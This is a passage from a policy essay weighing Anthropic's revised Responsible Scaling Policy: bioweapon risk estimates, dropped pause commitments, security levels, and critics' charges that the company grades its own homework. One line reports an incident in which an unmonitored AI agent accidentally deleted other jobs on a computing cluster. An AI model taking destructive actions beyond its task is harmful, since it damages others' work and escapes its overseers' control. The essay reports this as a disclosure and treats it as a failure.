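Even so, the old limit would probably not have stopped Opus 4.6, so Anthropic was not using the February determination to excuse a decision that the old policy would have forbidden. Without a convincing case that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic would have had to treat it as having crossed it. Version 2.2 then required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written explanation of how the company had reduced misalignment risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic had just published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk that covered much of the same ground. The company would have had more to prove, but it could have kept the model in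 use.

The August case is less clear. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to need stronger security that could resist theft by states once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. In August its security was still at ASL-3, which does not aim to stop states that target the company specifically. Mowshowitz thought the tests showed that Mythos 5 could help considerably with biology, and he accused Anthropic of moving the goalposts.

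Anthropic had redefined the threshold in May to cover models able to replace scarce specialists. Under the older wording, with the burden of proof on the company, it might have had to improve its security or restrict the model. If so, it avoided these steps because of the new threshold and the loss of the pause commitment, not because of the list of benefits.

A numerical limit could have been much stricter than either version of the policy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in the August report that any one capable group had a 1–10% chance of trying to make a novel biological weapon, that an attempt had a 1–10% chance of succeeding, and that a successfully made weapon had a 5–20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives one in 500 per group, or about one in 50 per decade for ten such groups. Anthropic considered one in 50 to be at the high end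 of estimates. Mowshowitz thought several of the figures were too low.

The high estimate of one in 50 per decade is about one in 500 a year. To stay within Buhl and colleagues' example limit of one in 10 million a year, Anthropic's models could account for no more than one part in 20,000 of that danger. It is hard to see how any company could prove that about a model that is good at biology. If the limit were one in 1,000 a year, the models could account for up to half of the danger and still pass. Whether Anthropic would have failed a risk limit therefore depends heavily on the limit chosen, and the company has never published one.

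The change of policy is better evidence than either report that the benefits served as cover. Anthropic justified giving up its unilateral limit partly by the good it could do as a leading developer. It used those benefits, along with its argument about competitors, to justify a new rule that a dangerous release would be less likely to break, rather than to excuse a particular release that broke the old one. An outsider could have accused the company of breaking version 2.2 if it had trained a more capable model without the required security. Under version 3.4, the same decision could comply if Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and published an explanation.

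### Honesty and independence

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a limit is of little use if the company would abandon it under pressure. Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise but used the exception for competitors, which would have tempted it to call its marginal risk small whether or not that was true. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option, and came to see the update more favourably after a rather negative first reaction. They particularly value its coverage of models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and they know of no other company that explains its decisions in such a structured way.

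Their support has limits. They think Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. A pause would also have alarmed the public and might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report admitting high risk while the company carries on would have much less effect. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness. They conclude that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

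Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher and wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also describe a loss of trust, because Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was firmer than its footnote allowed. A company has to answer for such an impression if it defends its new policy as more honest.

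Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic "cannot be objective about" the August determination. He sees merit on both sides and accepts that several of the claimed benefits are real, but a company has a strong incentive to find that its own survival is good for the world. This objection does not show that the determination is wrong, but it does mean that outsiders should give little weight to the conclusion itself and look at the reasons, which so far include no estimate of how large the benefits are.

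Anthropic accepts part of the criticism, and says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. It bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and in February it wrote that it did not see its place at the frontier as something to preserve "at all costs". These are reasonable answers about the assessment of risk, but none of them provides an independent check on the benefits.

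The August report is good evidence that openness has value. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters, several training errors and an incident in which an unmonitored AI agent accidentally deleted other jobs on a computing cluster. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, changed his mind because the company revealed so much information it could have withheld. Anthropic might have been less frank if admitting a problem had obliged it to stop work. But most of these disclosures concern risks and failures, and Anthropic could publish them all without claiming that benefits justify risks. The case for candid Risk Reports is therefore stronger than the case for including a risk-benefit determination in them.

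A company that stops is also less certain to fall behind than Anthropic suggests. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI paused training runs for two weeks in 2026 without obviously losing ground to competitors. Two weeks is much shorter than the time Anthropic might need to build defences against state attackers, so the example does not settle the argument, but it shows that a leading developer can sometimes stop for a while without obvious harm to its position. A policy could require pauses of that length even if longer ones would need the agreement of the whole industry.
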